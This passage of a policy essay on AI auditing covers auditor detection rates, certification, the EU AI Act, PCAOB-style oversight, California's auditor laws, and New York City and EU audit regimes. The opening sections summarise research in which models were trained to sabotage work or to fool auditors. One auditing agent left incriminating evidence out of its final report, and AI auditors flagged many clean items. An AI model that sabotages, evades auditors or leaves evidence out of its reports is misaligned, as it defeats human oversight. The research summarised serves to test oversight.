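An Anthropic team had much better results with an easier task. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work, without training them to conceal it, and added two benign models. A human auditor working with an AI auditing agent identified all five correctly within two hours. Taylor's team audited models that opponents had trained specifically to fool the team, which probably explains much of the difference. Both tests are too small to yield a reliable detection rate.

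Some larger tests include only flawed systems. In 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that an AI auditor had uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours. For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations. Their AI investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat tools and 58.0% with the best additional tool. It could submit ten guesses about each model, and one correct guess counted as success. The score therefore measures how often the investigator included the right answer among its guesses, but not how many false accusations it made.

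False alarms matter because an auditor can catch every fault by flagging everything. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), auditors had up to 90 minutes to examine records of research that might contain planted sabotage. Lowering the level of suspicion needed to flag a record raised the share of sabotage they caught from 51% to 82%, but it also raised the share of clean records they wrongly flagged from 31% to 73%.

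Those rates would be even less useful where sabotage is rare. If 1% of 10,000 records contained sabotage, the auditors would catch 51 of the 100 sabotaged records and wrongly flag 3,069 of the 9,900 clean ones. Only about 1.6% of the flagged records would contain sabotage, so an insurer would soon stop reading them.

AI auditors have the same problem. In an exploratory trial in *CrossAudit* (2026), AI auditing blocked all ten items that contained no planted defect, although many of the objections were correct by the letter of the rules. *Priced, not passed* (Theodoro and Theodoro, 2026) planted defects in the invented accounts of Brazilian companies. It priced each missed defect at the legal penalty a company could expect, and each false finding at 250 reais for the time spent on it. Adding an AI agent to a strong set of fixed rules produced 9 more correct findings and 123 false ones. Average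 costs fell slightly, possibly by chance, but rose for 45 of the 54 companies where the agent made any difference. This result is also exploratory because a check on the scoring system failed.

Fixed rules are very good at catching anticipated faults. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) compared a rule-based checker with AI judges on 553 faults planted in research evidence. The checker found all of them, while one AI judge found 342 and a second AI judge, equipped with a calculator, found 319. None raised a false alarm on the 19 sound examples. But a rule written to compare totals will not detect a missing physiotherapist's note, so an auditor needs rules for predictable faults and another method for the rest.

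The insurer's auditor could take a test of this kind before its first audit. A separate body would prepare, say, 200 treatment requests, remove a decisive document from what the agent retrieves in 50 of them, and leave the other 150 intact. The auditor would have to publish the share of the 50 it found and the share of the 150 it wrongly flagged. Ghanem and Al-Bander ask auditors to report the two rates together wherever they have been measured. The test should also cover the whole agent, including its document searches, since a firm could do well on a test of the model alone and still repeat the original mistake.

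### Why a named person should sign

Under Ghanem and Al-Bander's protocol, AI systems may gather evidence and suggest what might be wrong, but only a named human with the authority to withhold the audit opinion may issue it. They note that British and American audit regulators also expect people to remain responsible when firms use generative AI.

One reason to have a person sign the audit is to make clear who is accountable. A firm has to answer for its AI auditor just as the insurer does for its agent, but in a large firm it may be hard to establish who decided that the evidence was sufficient. A signature identifies that person and gives them a personal reason to refuse to sign if the evidence is insufficient.

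Human review can also improve an audit's result. When Anthropic's auditing agent worked alone, it exposed only one of the three sabotaging models. In its notes on the roughly 2,100 individual transcripts it had produced, it almost always identified the sabotage correctly. But it left the incriminating examples for the other two models out of its overall report, and their average scores were similar to those of the benign models. The human auditor found the evidence by reading the most suspicious transcripts.

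AI models are also inconsistent at ordinary financial auditing. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on tasks that junior auditors do, such as checking recorded amounts against invoices. The best model passed 69% of the tasks on a single attempt, but only 44% on every one of eight attempts. A reviewer who saw one good result could not assume that the next would be as good.

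A signature can still become a formality, like the "confirm" that the insurer's employee clicks on three hundred denials a day. To prevent this, the signatory needs time to repeat some of the checks, access to the underlying records as well as the AI's summary, and results from planted-fault tests showing how often the tool misses a fault or reports one that isn't there. Firms may not have those results. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a 2025 review by Britain's Financial Reporting Council, which found that none of the six largest UK audit firms formally monitored how their automated tools affected audit quality.

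## Who licenses, inspects and disciplines the auditors

The firm that audited the insurer's agent never tested whether it retrieved the right documents. Suppose the firm had also copied most of its report from one it wrote for another insurer. To discover this, someone would have to read the firm's working papers (the notes, test results and calculations behind the report), and to discipline the firm, they would need the power to fine it or stop it from working. If the stroke patient wanted to sue the firm, the case would depend on whether it owed a duty to patients or only to the insurer.

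Accusations of this kind surfaced in March 2026 against Delve, a start-up whose software helps companies obtain reports on their information security. In *Delve*, the anonymous writer DeepDelver (2026) alleged that the company faked evidence and drafted audit firms' conclusions, which the firms then approved without real checks. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that Delve denies the allegation about its choice of auditors. It also warns that companies relying on flawed certificates may face liability. Whether or not the allegations are true, they came from an anonymous writer rather than a body that oversees auditors, and Analytics Drift reported no formal action by any regulator as of 4 April.

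### The chain above a certificate

An insurer that wants its AI management certified applies to a certification body, a firm that employs or hires auditors. The auditors compare the insurer's policies, responsibilities and procedures for controlling its AI with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems. If the certification body is satisfied, it issues a certificate.

A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, oversees the certification body. It reads a sample of the certification body's files, watches its auditors at work, and can suspend or withdraw its accreditation. Accreditation bodies in different countries also review one another, so a customer in one country can rely on a certificate from another. Each level mainly checks the procedures of the level below, so the foreign reviewers will never look at the insurer's agent, and the accreditation body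 might never open the insurer's file. A firm can also sell certificates without accreditation, and customers often don't check for it.

Since July 2025, certification bodies have had a dedicated standard, ISO/IEC 42006, which adds AI-specific requirements to the general standard for bodies that certify management systems (ISO, 2025). According to BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025), specific competence criteria are needed because the market is new. Accreditation bodies can assess certifiers against the standard (iTeh Standards, *ISO/IEC FDIS 42006*, 2025).

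ISO's contents list includes conflicts of interest, liability, technical competence, access to the client's documents, follow-up visits, suspension of certificates, and complaints. Fourteen of the 31 pages deal with how long an audit should take. Audit length matters because cutting days is the easiest way for a certifier to undercut its competitors.

For a certificate of this kind, the auditors could confirm that the insurer has put someone in charge of the agent, assesses its risks and has a procedure for correcting wrongful denials. All of this could have been true on the day the agent failed to retrieve the physiotherapist's note, so the certificate does not show that any particular decision was correct. ISO says the standard can also support certification schemes for products and services. A product certificate could cover version 3.1 of the agent and state its rate of wrongful denials.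 That would give the patient more information, but it couldn't establish whether their own denial was wrongful.

### Notified bodies under the EU AI Act

The AI Act uses notified bodies, the testing organisations that European product-safety law has long relied on to check risky products before they go on sale. Each member state has a notifying authority, which assesses applicants, designates those that are competent and independent, and monitors them afterwards. It can restrict, suspend or withdraw a designation. A notified body must give the authority its documentation on request, including the developer's documents, and must carry liability insurance unless the state takes on the liability.

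These are stronger powers than an accreditation body usually has, but they will apply to few of the systems that make consequential decisions. The Act lists eight areas in which stand-alone AI systems can count as high-risk, and only biometrics, such as face recognition, can require a notified body. The European Commission's *Article 43* explains that a developer of a biometric system must use a notified body unless it has fully applied the official technical standards, in which case it may assess the system itself instead.

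In the other seven areas, which include employment, education and essential services, the developer assesses itself. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* sets out the steps: the developer verifies its own quality management system, examines its technical documentation, and checks its design process. A hiring agent could therefore reach the market without an outsider examining it. The insurer's agent might not even need self-assessment, because the list mentions risk assessment and pricing in health insurance but not a private insurer's decisions on claims.

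Where the Act requires a notified body, the developer can choose any of them, so it could look for a lenient one. Under the text quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*, a public market surveillance authority acts as the notified body instead if police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the biometric system. The EU evidently thought developers should not choose their own examiner in those cases, though it is hard to see why the same reasoning would not cover a system that decides who gets a job.

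AI inside products such as medical devices follows the assessment route in the law on those products, often with a notified body. Under the 2026 amendments, the AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery, and the Commission is left to add AI requirements under machinery law, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*. The amendments also postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards and the notified bodies were not ready. Employment and credit assessment are among the uses that gained an extra sixteen months, until December 2027, according to National Law Review.

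### What financial auditing can teach

Financial auditors once oversaw themselves. After accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A firm must register with the Board before it audits a company publicly traded in the United States. The Board inspects the largest firms every year and the others at least every three years. Its inspectors select audits and read the working papers, which firms must keep for seven years. The Board can fine a firm, cancel its registration and bar individuals from auditing these companies.

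The Act also reduced the conflict of interest. The company still pays its auditor, but a committee of independent directors, not the managers, hires it. The auditor may not sell the company certain other services, such as bookkeeping, and the partner leading the audit must hand over to someone else after five years.

The Board's record is mixed. Oliver's *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* compares the Delve allegations with BF Borgers, an accounting firm that the SEC charged in 2024 over fabricated audit documentation. The SEC, which said the fraud affected more than 1,500 filings, permanently barred the firm from practising before it. PCAOB inspectors had already flagged deficiencies in the firm's audits, so inspection worked better than follow-up. Bloomberg Government's *High-Profile Frauds Renew Spotlight on Audit Firm Failures* (2025) describes newer accusations in a lawsuit and a congressional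 report, including that senior partners campaigned to keep a bank as a client. The bank received a clean audit and failed a few weeks later.

AI regulators could copy the register, the inspections, the duty to keep papers and the power to bar people, but not yet the standards. Accounting rules define when a sale counts as revenue, and auditing standards set out how auditors gather evidence of it. No comparable rules define what share of wrongful denials is tolerable, how many cases an auditor should test, or whether the test must include the agent's document searches. Agents also change faster than accounts. A company's accounts for 2025 will not change after the audit, except by a formal correction, but the insurer could replace its agent's model a week after receiving a clean report.

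This limits what an inspector could do, but an inspector could still recognise a copied report, an invented test result or an undisclosed payment without a standard of AI safety. It would be much harder to discipline the insurer's auditor for a real but narrow test, because the auditor could reply that nobody had told it to test anything else. A public board could therefore start punishing dishonesty now, while the standards for punishing poor work are still being developed.

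### California's register and its designated verifiers

California enacted two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The term covers audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. To register, an auditor must give its qualifications, the standards it applies and the basis for any claims about its accuracy. The agency does not check whether the auditor is competent, and must publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

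The conduct rules are firmer. An auditor may not examine its own work or have an interest that would reasonably impair its independence, though ordinary pay for the audit does not count as such an interest. People who held relevant jobs at the auditee in the previous twelve months cannot work on the audit. An earlier version of the law also barred auditors from joining the auditee for twelve months after the audit. The final law only forbids them to seek or accept a job there while taking part in the audit, so they can apply as soon as their work on it ends.

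Each report has to describe the audit's limitations, including anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess. If the insurer's audit had covered the whole agent, the firm would have had to disclose that it never tested document retrieval. However, the law doesn't require the auditor to give the report to anyone but the auditee. It also doesn't provide for routine inspections. The agency may investigate after someone reports misconduct, but a patient who hasn't seen the audit report will rarely know of any. The most likely informant is an employee of the auditor, and the law protects employees who come forward.

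The other law creates a higher grade of auditor. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the agency has until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organisations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks, and procedures for suspending them. A verifier may charge the company it assesses a market-rate fee, but the fee must not depend on the result.

The bill's history shows how much legal protection an audit can give the company that buys it. An early version made certification a defence when someone sued a developer for injury or property damage. Under a later version, certification created only a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could rebut. In the final law, an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This is an improvement, because a certificate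 that blocks lawsuits would give companies an even stronger reason to find a lenient certifier and would leave injured people worse off than if there had been no audit.

Neither law requires any company to be audited. New York City requires audits of hiring tools, and the EU requires them of very large online platforms. California had not yet enacted any requirement for an independent AI audit, according to *SB 813*, the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of an earlier version of the state's law. California is preparing to license auditors, while Virginia's law of April 2026 only directs a legislative commission to evaluate a framework for independent verifiers, according to Fathom (2026), an organisation that promotes the idea.

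### Whom an auditor owes a duty

| Scheme | Who can see the working papers | Who can punish a false report | Who the auditor works for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accredited certification of AI management | The accreditation body | The accreditation body, by suspending or withdrawing accreditation | The certified organisation |
| EU notified body | The notifying authority | The notifying authority, by restricting or withdrawing the designation | The developer, within duties set by the Act |
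| US audit of a listed company | The PCAOB and the SEC | Both, with fines and bans | The company, with some direct liability to investors |
| California registered AI auditor | The state agency, after a misconduct report | The agency, by removal from the register or referral to the Attorney General; for accountants, the state accountancy board | The auditee |
| California designated verifier | Depends on rules due by 2028 | The agency, by suspending or ending the designation | Whoever hires it |

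A dishonest auditor could also face prosecution or a lawsuit for fraud under any of these schemes. The stroke patient would find it harder to sue an auditor who was merely careless, because an auditor's contract is with its client and courts have been wary of letting others sue over a negligent report. In *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to let a lender that had relied on accountants' certificate sue them for negligence. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Some American states have since extended auditors' duty of care to people who the auditor knew would rely on the report.

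Even that would not help the patient, who never saw the audit and so could not have relied on it. Jake Moffatt won against Air Canada partly because Moffatt had relied on what the airline's chatbot said. People subject to an automated decision usually don't choose the system or check its certificate first.

Legislators can let third parties sue auditors. The US Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue accountants over false statements they certified in a share offering, generally without having to prove that they read the statements. Medical device certification is a closer parallel to AI auditing. The German company TÜV Rheinland was the notified body (the outside assessor required by EU law) for a French maker of breast implants that secretly used industrial silicone. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies have a role in protecting patients,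 but left it to national law whether a patient could claim damages. Germany's highest civil court then rejected Schmitt's claim. In a case brought by other women, a Paris appeal court ruled in 2021 that the company had been negligent.

The case against a broad duty is that one faulty audit could affect every patient the agent refuses, and few firms could insure against that. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow best practice, without leaving a gap in liability. A workable compromise might let patients sue when an auditor knew its report was false or did not care whether it was, and leave honest mistakes to the regulator. This compromise only makes sense if the regulator reads auditors' working papers, so California's lack of routine inspections matters.

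### Proposals for an overseer

Researchers were asking for this kind of oversight before the current laws existed. In 2022, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, in *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), published a survey of the field. They identified 438 people at 189 organisations, interviewed ten leading figures and received 152 survey responses. Only 56 respondents had taken part in an AI audit, and only 11 had done so as a third party, so the results describe a small and perhaps unrepresentative group. The paper made six recommendations:

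- Require owners and operators of AI systems to undergo independent audits against clear standards.
- Tell people when an algorithm is making decisions about them.
- Make key audit findings available for peer review.
- Take account of real harm, with standard ways to report incidents and respond to them.
- Involve the people most likely to be harmed.
- Evaluate auditors formally, and possibly accredit them.

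California has started work on accrediting auditors but has left the audits voluntary. It also did not adopt the recommendation to publish findings, which would have let outsiders check them.

The paper reserves the term "third-party" for auditors with no contract with the company they audit, which makes the insurer's auditor a second party. It also records a dispute over the term. The recruitment firm pymetrics had advertised a peer-reviewed third-party audit of its software, although it had funded the study and several of its employees were co-authors. Other researchers protested in an open letter.

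Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, use the term more loosely and argue that the arrangements matter more than the label. They compare audits in finance, environmental protection, health and other fields on five features: how the audit's target and scope are chosen, how independent the auditor is, what access and legal protection the auditor gets, what standards govern the work, and what must happen after the auditor reports. They propose an audit oversight board for AI. They warn against copying audits of companies' environmental and social conduct, where the criteria are so vague that a certificate can mean very little.

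Some of the best evidence that such arrangements matter comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which some plants were randomly assigned an auditor, who was paid from a central fund and whose readings other inspectors sometimes checked. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which change caused these results. A pollution reading is also easier to repeat than an audit of an AI agent. Still, the experiment gives regulators good reason to try assigning auditors instead of only asking them to disclose who pays them.

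Official examiners can also miss problems. Raji and colleagues point out that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested face-recognition software for years without measuring whether it worked equally well for different groups. NIST began measuring this after outside researchers published an audit called Gender Shades, and it found that some software misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men. A licensing law should not stop outside researchers from doing such audits. California's appears not to, since it covers people who assess a system on behalf of someone else, which academics testing a public product usually don't do.

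Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, to oversee those who audit the companies building the most capable models. The non-profit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards. This oversight would supplement the disclosure rules, standard contract terms and cooling-off periods they recommend for auditors.

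They also want each audit to state how much confidence it supports, using four assurance levels. At the lowest, which they consider the best of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. The second requires more access to confidential material and an examination of the whole organisation. At the highest, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible. The scale would be useful well beyond those companies, because a reader of the insurer's certificate would see that the auditor had taken most of its information on trust. Conclusions would also lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer held, for example after the insurer changed its agent's model.

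The UK government has started with the individuals who assess AI. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (September 2025) sets out plans for a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and, in time, professional certification or registration. A professional body could expel a member who signed a false report, but expulsion would have little effect unless customers insisted on hiring members.

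Evaluators have also written rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum, whose members include the research organisations METR and Transluce, has published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in third-party evaluations. Evaluators can cite it as grounds for refusing a company's terms. The standard is voluntary, so the evaluators most in need of discipline can choose not to adopt it.

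Dario Amodei's proposal of November 2026 would make outside testing compulsory and place evaluators inside AI companies, which would solve much of the access problem. Evaluators who work in the building can read internal messages and watch tests as they happen. But an evaluator who spends every day with the company's staff may start to see things their way. A public body could help prevent this by employing the evaluators, moving them between companies and having access to their notes.

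### Capture, cost and the shortage of auditors

A public overseer could fall under the influence of the companies it oversees. Gizmodo described the two California laws as approved by the AI industry, and SB 813 gives some reason for concern. It requires the agency's working groups to include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, but lists consumer and labour groups only among those the agency consults "as appropriate". The agency needs the engineers' knowledge, but they should not outnumber everyone else. Sarbanes-Oxley dealt with a similar problem by allowing only two of the PCAOB's five members to be current or former certified public accountants. It also funds the Board through compulsory fees on listed companies and securities dealers, so audit firms cannot threaten its budget by withholding money.

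The register's cost is modest for a large state but could be heavy for small auditors. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The final law caps registration fees at the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If 100 auditors split a $5 million cost equally, each would pay $50,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily afford this, but a university group or charity might drop out, leaving fewer auditors and probably less independent ones. Fees based on an auditor's revenue, or a levy on companies that deploy high-risk systems, would avoid this.

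The shortage of qualified people is the most serious of the three objections. An auditor of the insurer's agent has to understand medical rules, statistics and software that searches hospital records, and few people know all three. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors subcontract or form consortia to fill gaps in their expertise, but this does not create more experts. If a government made audits compulsory for every high-risk system at once, companies would have to hire whoever was available, which would benefit firms that sell quick certificates.

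If regulators wait to require audits, few people will train to do them. A regulator could begin by requiring audits for a small number of uses in which errors do serious harm, such as denials of hospital care, and admit only auditors that pass a test of finding deliberately planted faults. It could then extend the requirement to other uses as more auditors qualify.

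## How audit laws have worked in hiring and on online platforms

Unlike California, New York City and the European Union already require some companies to have their automated systems audited. The city's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers to commission yearly bias audits of certain hiring tools. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms to pay for a yearly audit of their compliance with the act, and the platforms published the first reports in late 2024. The two laws show what happens when audits become compulsory, although most of the systems involved rank job applicants or videos and are not agents.

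### What a bias audit calculates

Local Law 144 covers software that scores, classifies or ranks candidates for a job or promotion. An employer must have an independent auditor test the software every year. The employer must also post the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the software.

The auditor compares how the tool treats men and women, different racial and ethnic groups, and combinations such as Hispanic women. For each group, the auditor calculates a selection rate, which is the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward. The impact ratio is the group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. For tools that give scores, LexBlog describes a similar calculation using the share of each group that scores highly.

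Suppose a tool advances 200 of 500 men (40%) and 132 of 400 women (33%). The impact ratio for women is 0.33 / 0.40, or 0.825. American regulators use a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool had a ratio of 0.4 could publish that figure and keep using the tool, although it might face a claim under other anti-discrimination laws.

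The ratio depends on whom the auditor counts. Suppose the tool also rejected 100 applicants who had not stated their sex. If all were women, the true selection rate for women would be 132 out of 500, or 26.4%, and the ratio would fall to 0.66. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) warn that missing demographic data could hide violations of the four-fifths rule. Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, because a few people can distort a small group's rate. *Null Compliance* (2024), an early study of the law, found that published audits omitted 20% of impact ratios for this reason, mostly those of Indigenous groups. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that employers can also exclude some periods of past data if they disclose the exclusion.

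The audit does not cover age or disability. An audit of the software in *Mobley v. Workday* could therefore give excellent ratios without showing how the software treated applicants over forty.

The city's definition of an independent auditor requires "objective and impartial judgment". According to JD Supra's *NYC Publishes Final Rule for AEDT Law and Identifies New Enforcement Date*, the definition excludes anyone who helps to use, develop or distribute the tool, has an employment relationship with the employer, or has a direct or material indirect financial interest in the tool. The employer still chooses and pays the auditor, who would therefore get 2 out of 3 for control on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale.

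### Employers who decide that the law does not apply

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might. They and the researchers found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%). Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent employers of less qualified workers.

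These figures don't mean that 95% of the employers broke the law. Some may not have used a hiring tool, and others may have decided that the law did not cover theirs. The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rule, this means that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

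An employer that bases 40% of its decision on the tool's score, 30% on an interview and 30% on a work sample needs an audit. If it changes the weights to 33%, 34% and 33%, it no longer needs one, although the software is the same and the score still affects who gets the job. Nobody outside the company can see the weights. *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers* (Mufson, Moss and Lamm, 2023) noted before enforcement began that the definition appeared to allow this kind of unaudited use. *Null Compliance* reports that 23 of the 26 employers that answered its researchers' questions said the law did not apply to them.

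The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for the resulting uncertainty. When an audit is missing, job seekers and regulators can't tell whether the employer has broken the law, because they don't know whether it was required to have one.

Employers also have a reason to hide unfavourable audits. Someone suing for discrimination could use a published report as evidence, and the damages might far exceed the penalty for not publishing, which is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, for a single continuing violation. Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, and possibly most, violate that rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios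 below 0.8 in two categories. The published ratios are therefore poor evidence of how hiring tools in general treat people.

A year later, little had changed. Gerchick and colleagues collected every public audit they could find up to early November 2024, which came to 44 reports covering 116 audits, from about 2% of the Fortune 500.

### How New York City enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has relied mainly on complaints to enforce Local Law 144. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The department received only two complaints about hiring tools in that time, according to Hoodline (2026). People rarely complain about software they don't know has screened them, and those who did call might not have got through. The city misrouted 75% of test calls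 by the Comptroller's staff, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. They did not prove any of these, but a gap that wide suggests that the department was missing violations it could have found. The Comptroller called the department's enforcement "ineffective". Enforcement matters most when employers neither disclose their use of AI nor post an audit, and the department had particular trouble with those cases, according to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

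The department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. In May 2026, city council members introduced a bill to create an office that would take complaints about AI and recommend enforcement. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how automated hiring tools affect employees. Under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, the department has a larger budget, more staff and a research division. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to prepare by making an inventory of their automated hiring tools. More investigators should catch more employers who ignore the law, but these measures do not seem to change the definition that lets employers exclude themselves from it.

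### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

The DSA leaves companies less room to decide that they need no audit, because the European Commission designates the platforms and search engines that must be audited and publishes the list. The duty applies to those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population. Peers (2026) reports in *Digital Services Act* that the Commission added ChatGPT in August 2026 as a very large search engine, which extends the duty to a general-purpose AI system.

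Under Article 37, the platform pays for the audit. The auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous twelve months and must promise not to do so in the next twelve. An auditor may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. These limits are stricter than New York's, though the platform still picks its auditor.

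The auditor must judge, with "a reasonable level of assurance", whether the platform complied with its duties under the Act. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) reproduces the three possible opinions: positive, positive with comments, and negative. Unless the opinion is positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The platform then has one month to adopt a report explaining how it will carry out the measures. It may refuse to carry them out, but it must justify the refusal and describe any alternative measures.

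Nineteen platforms went through the first round, and every one except Wikipedia received a negative opinion overall. That result is less damning than it looks, because failing a single duty was enough. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, an article from the accounting firm KPMG, gives the breakdown by individual duty:

| Opinion | First round, 2024 | Second round, 2025 |
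|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

KPMG interprets these figures as an improvement in compliance. It also audits some of the platforms, so it has an interest in showing that the audits work. Platforms may have fixed their problems, but the group of platforms also changed between the rounds, and auditors could have become more lenient. The percentages alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

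The most common failure in the second round concerned people's ability to challenge a decision. When someone reports illegal content, the platform must promptly tell them what it decided and how to seek redress. Auditors gave negative opinions on this duty in 43% of the reports, according to KPMG's *2024 DSA audit reports benchmark*.

### Different methods and missing opinions

A "positive" finding from one auditor may be weaker evidence of compliance than the same finding from another. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared eight platforms on the duty to let influencers declare paid content. The auditors found all eight compliant, but they interpreted the duty differently, and some tested it more rigorously than others.

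Part of the trouble is that the Act does not define many of its terms. Platforms must assess "systemic risks", such as harm to minors, every year and before they launch any feature likely to have a "critical impact" on those risks, but nobody has defined a critical impact. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) found that the auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search responded by recommending clearer internal policies on when to carry out such an assessment. None said that a particular launch should have had one. Platforms therefore largely write the standard that their auditors apply, much as the insurer's managers chose their own 4% limit.

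The auditors' methods are also poorly suited to software that responds to its users. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The auditors followed a general assurance standard and used techniques from financial auditing: inspecting documents, interviewing managers, and watching or repeating a procedure. These techniques can establish that a control existed on the day of the check, but a recommendation algorithm may behave differently with another user or a week later.

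Auditors who rely on a platform's own explanations also risk being misled. Solarova and colleagues cite research in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who checked only that TikTok provides explanations would have missed that these were false. Solarova and colleagues propose creating simulated users and recording what the algorithm shows them. The insurer's auditor could similarly submit invented treatment requests, with the decisive note stored in a different hospital database each time.

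In the first round, the auditors of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok gave no opinion on the most important duties, those on systemic risk, because the Commission was already investigating those platforms. They were following guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes the accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG. Those three firms carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. The group's stated reason is that the Commission may have evidence the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear liability if the Commission later disagrees with them.

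The stated reason seems weak to me, because an auditor can always limit its conclusion to the evidence it examined. Albert also cites the legal scholar Daniel Holznagel, who doubts that the Act permits such refusals. The Commission had not formally addressed the question by December 2025.

### What happened when an auditor was critical

FTI Consulting did not follow the guidance when it audited X, formerly Twitter. It gave negative opinions on how X assessed and reduced systemic risks. No other platform received a negative opinion on those duties in the first round of audits. FTI found that X had not properly examined how its recommendations, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected those risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of the risks from data but did not produce it.

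X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, arguing that the Commission was still investigating and might reach a different conclusion. For the second round of audits, X hired another firm, BDO, which belongs to the European Contact Group. BDO gave no opinion on the duties under investigation. X broke no rule by changing auditors, and regular rotation can protect independence. But the change let X replace a negative opinion with no opinion, even though the underlying problems might have remained. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for failures of transparency, not for its handling of systemic risk.

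Keeping a critical auditor does not guarantee a remedy either, because a negative opinion gives the Commission evidence but does not oblige it to act. In the third round, whose reports were still coming out on 1 December 2026, FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, explain that the company had again refused to verify ages across its site. The company said that verification would endanger adult users' privacy and drive people to less safe sites, but FTI rejected that reasoning.

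No authority appears to have sanctioned an auditor for its work under either law. The Comptroller's review examined how a city department dealt with employers, not whether the bias auditors had done their job. In Britain, a regulator fined BDO £6.5 million in 2025 for faking audit evidence over several years, but Albert notes that the case was unrelated to X or the DSA. Academics have done most of the public checking of platform audits. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) examined reports on nineteen platforms and search engines and found significant problems in how auditors verified the platforms' transparency data. But researchers can read only what the platforms publish, and the reports give little detail about the evidence behind each opinion.

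### Applying the two laws' experience to an insurer's agent

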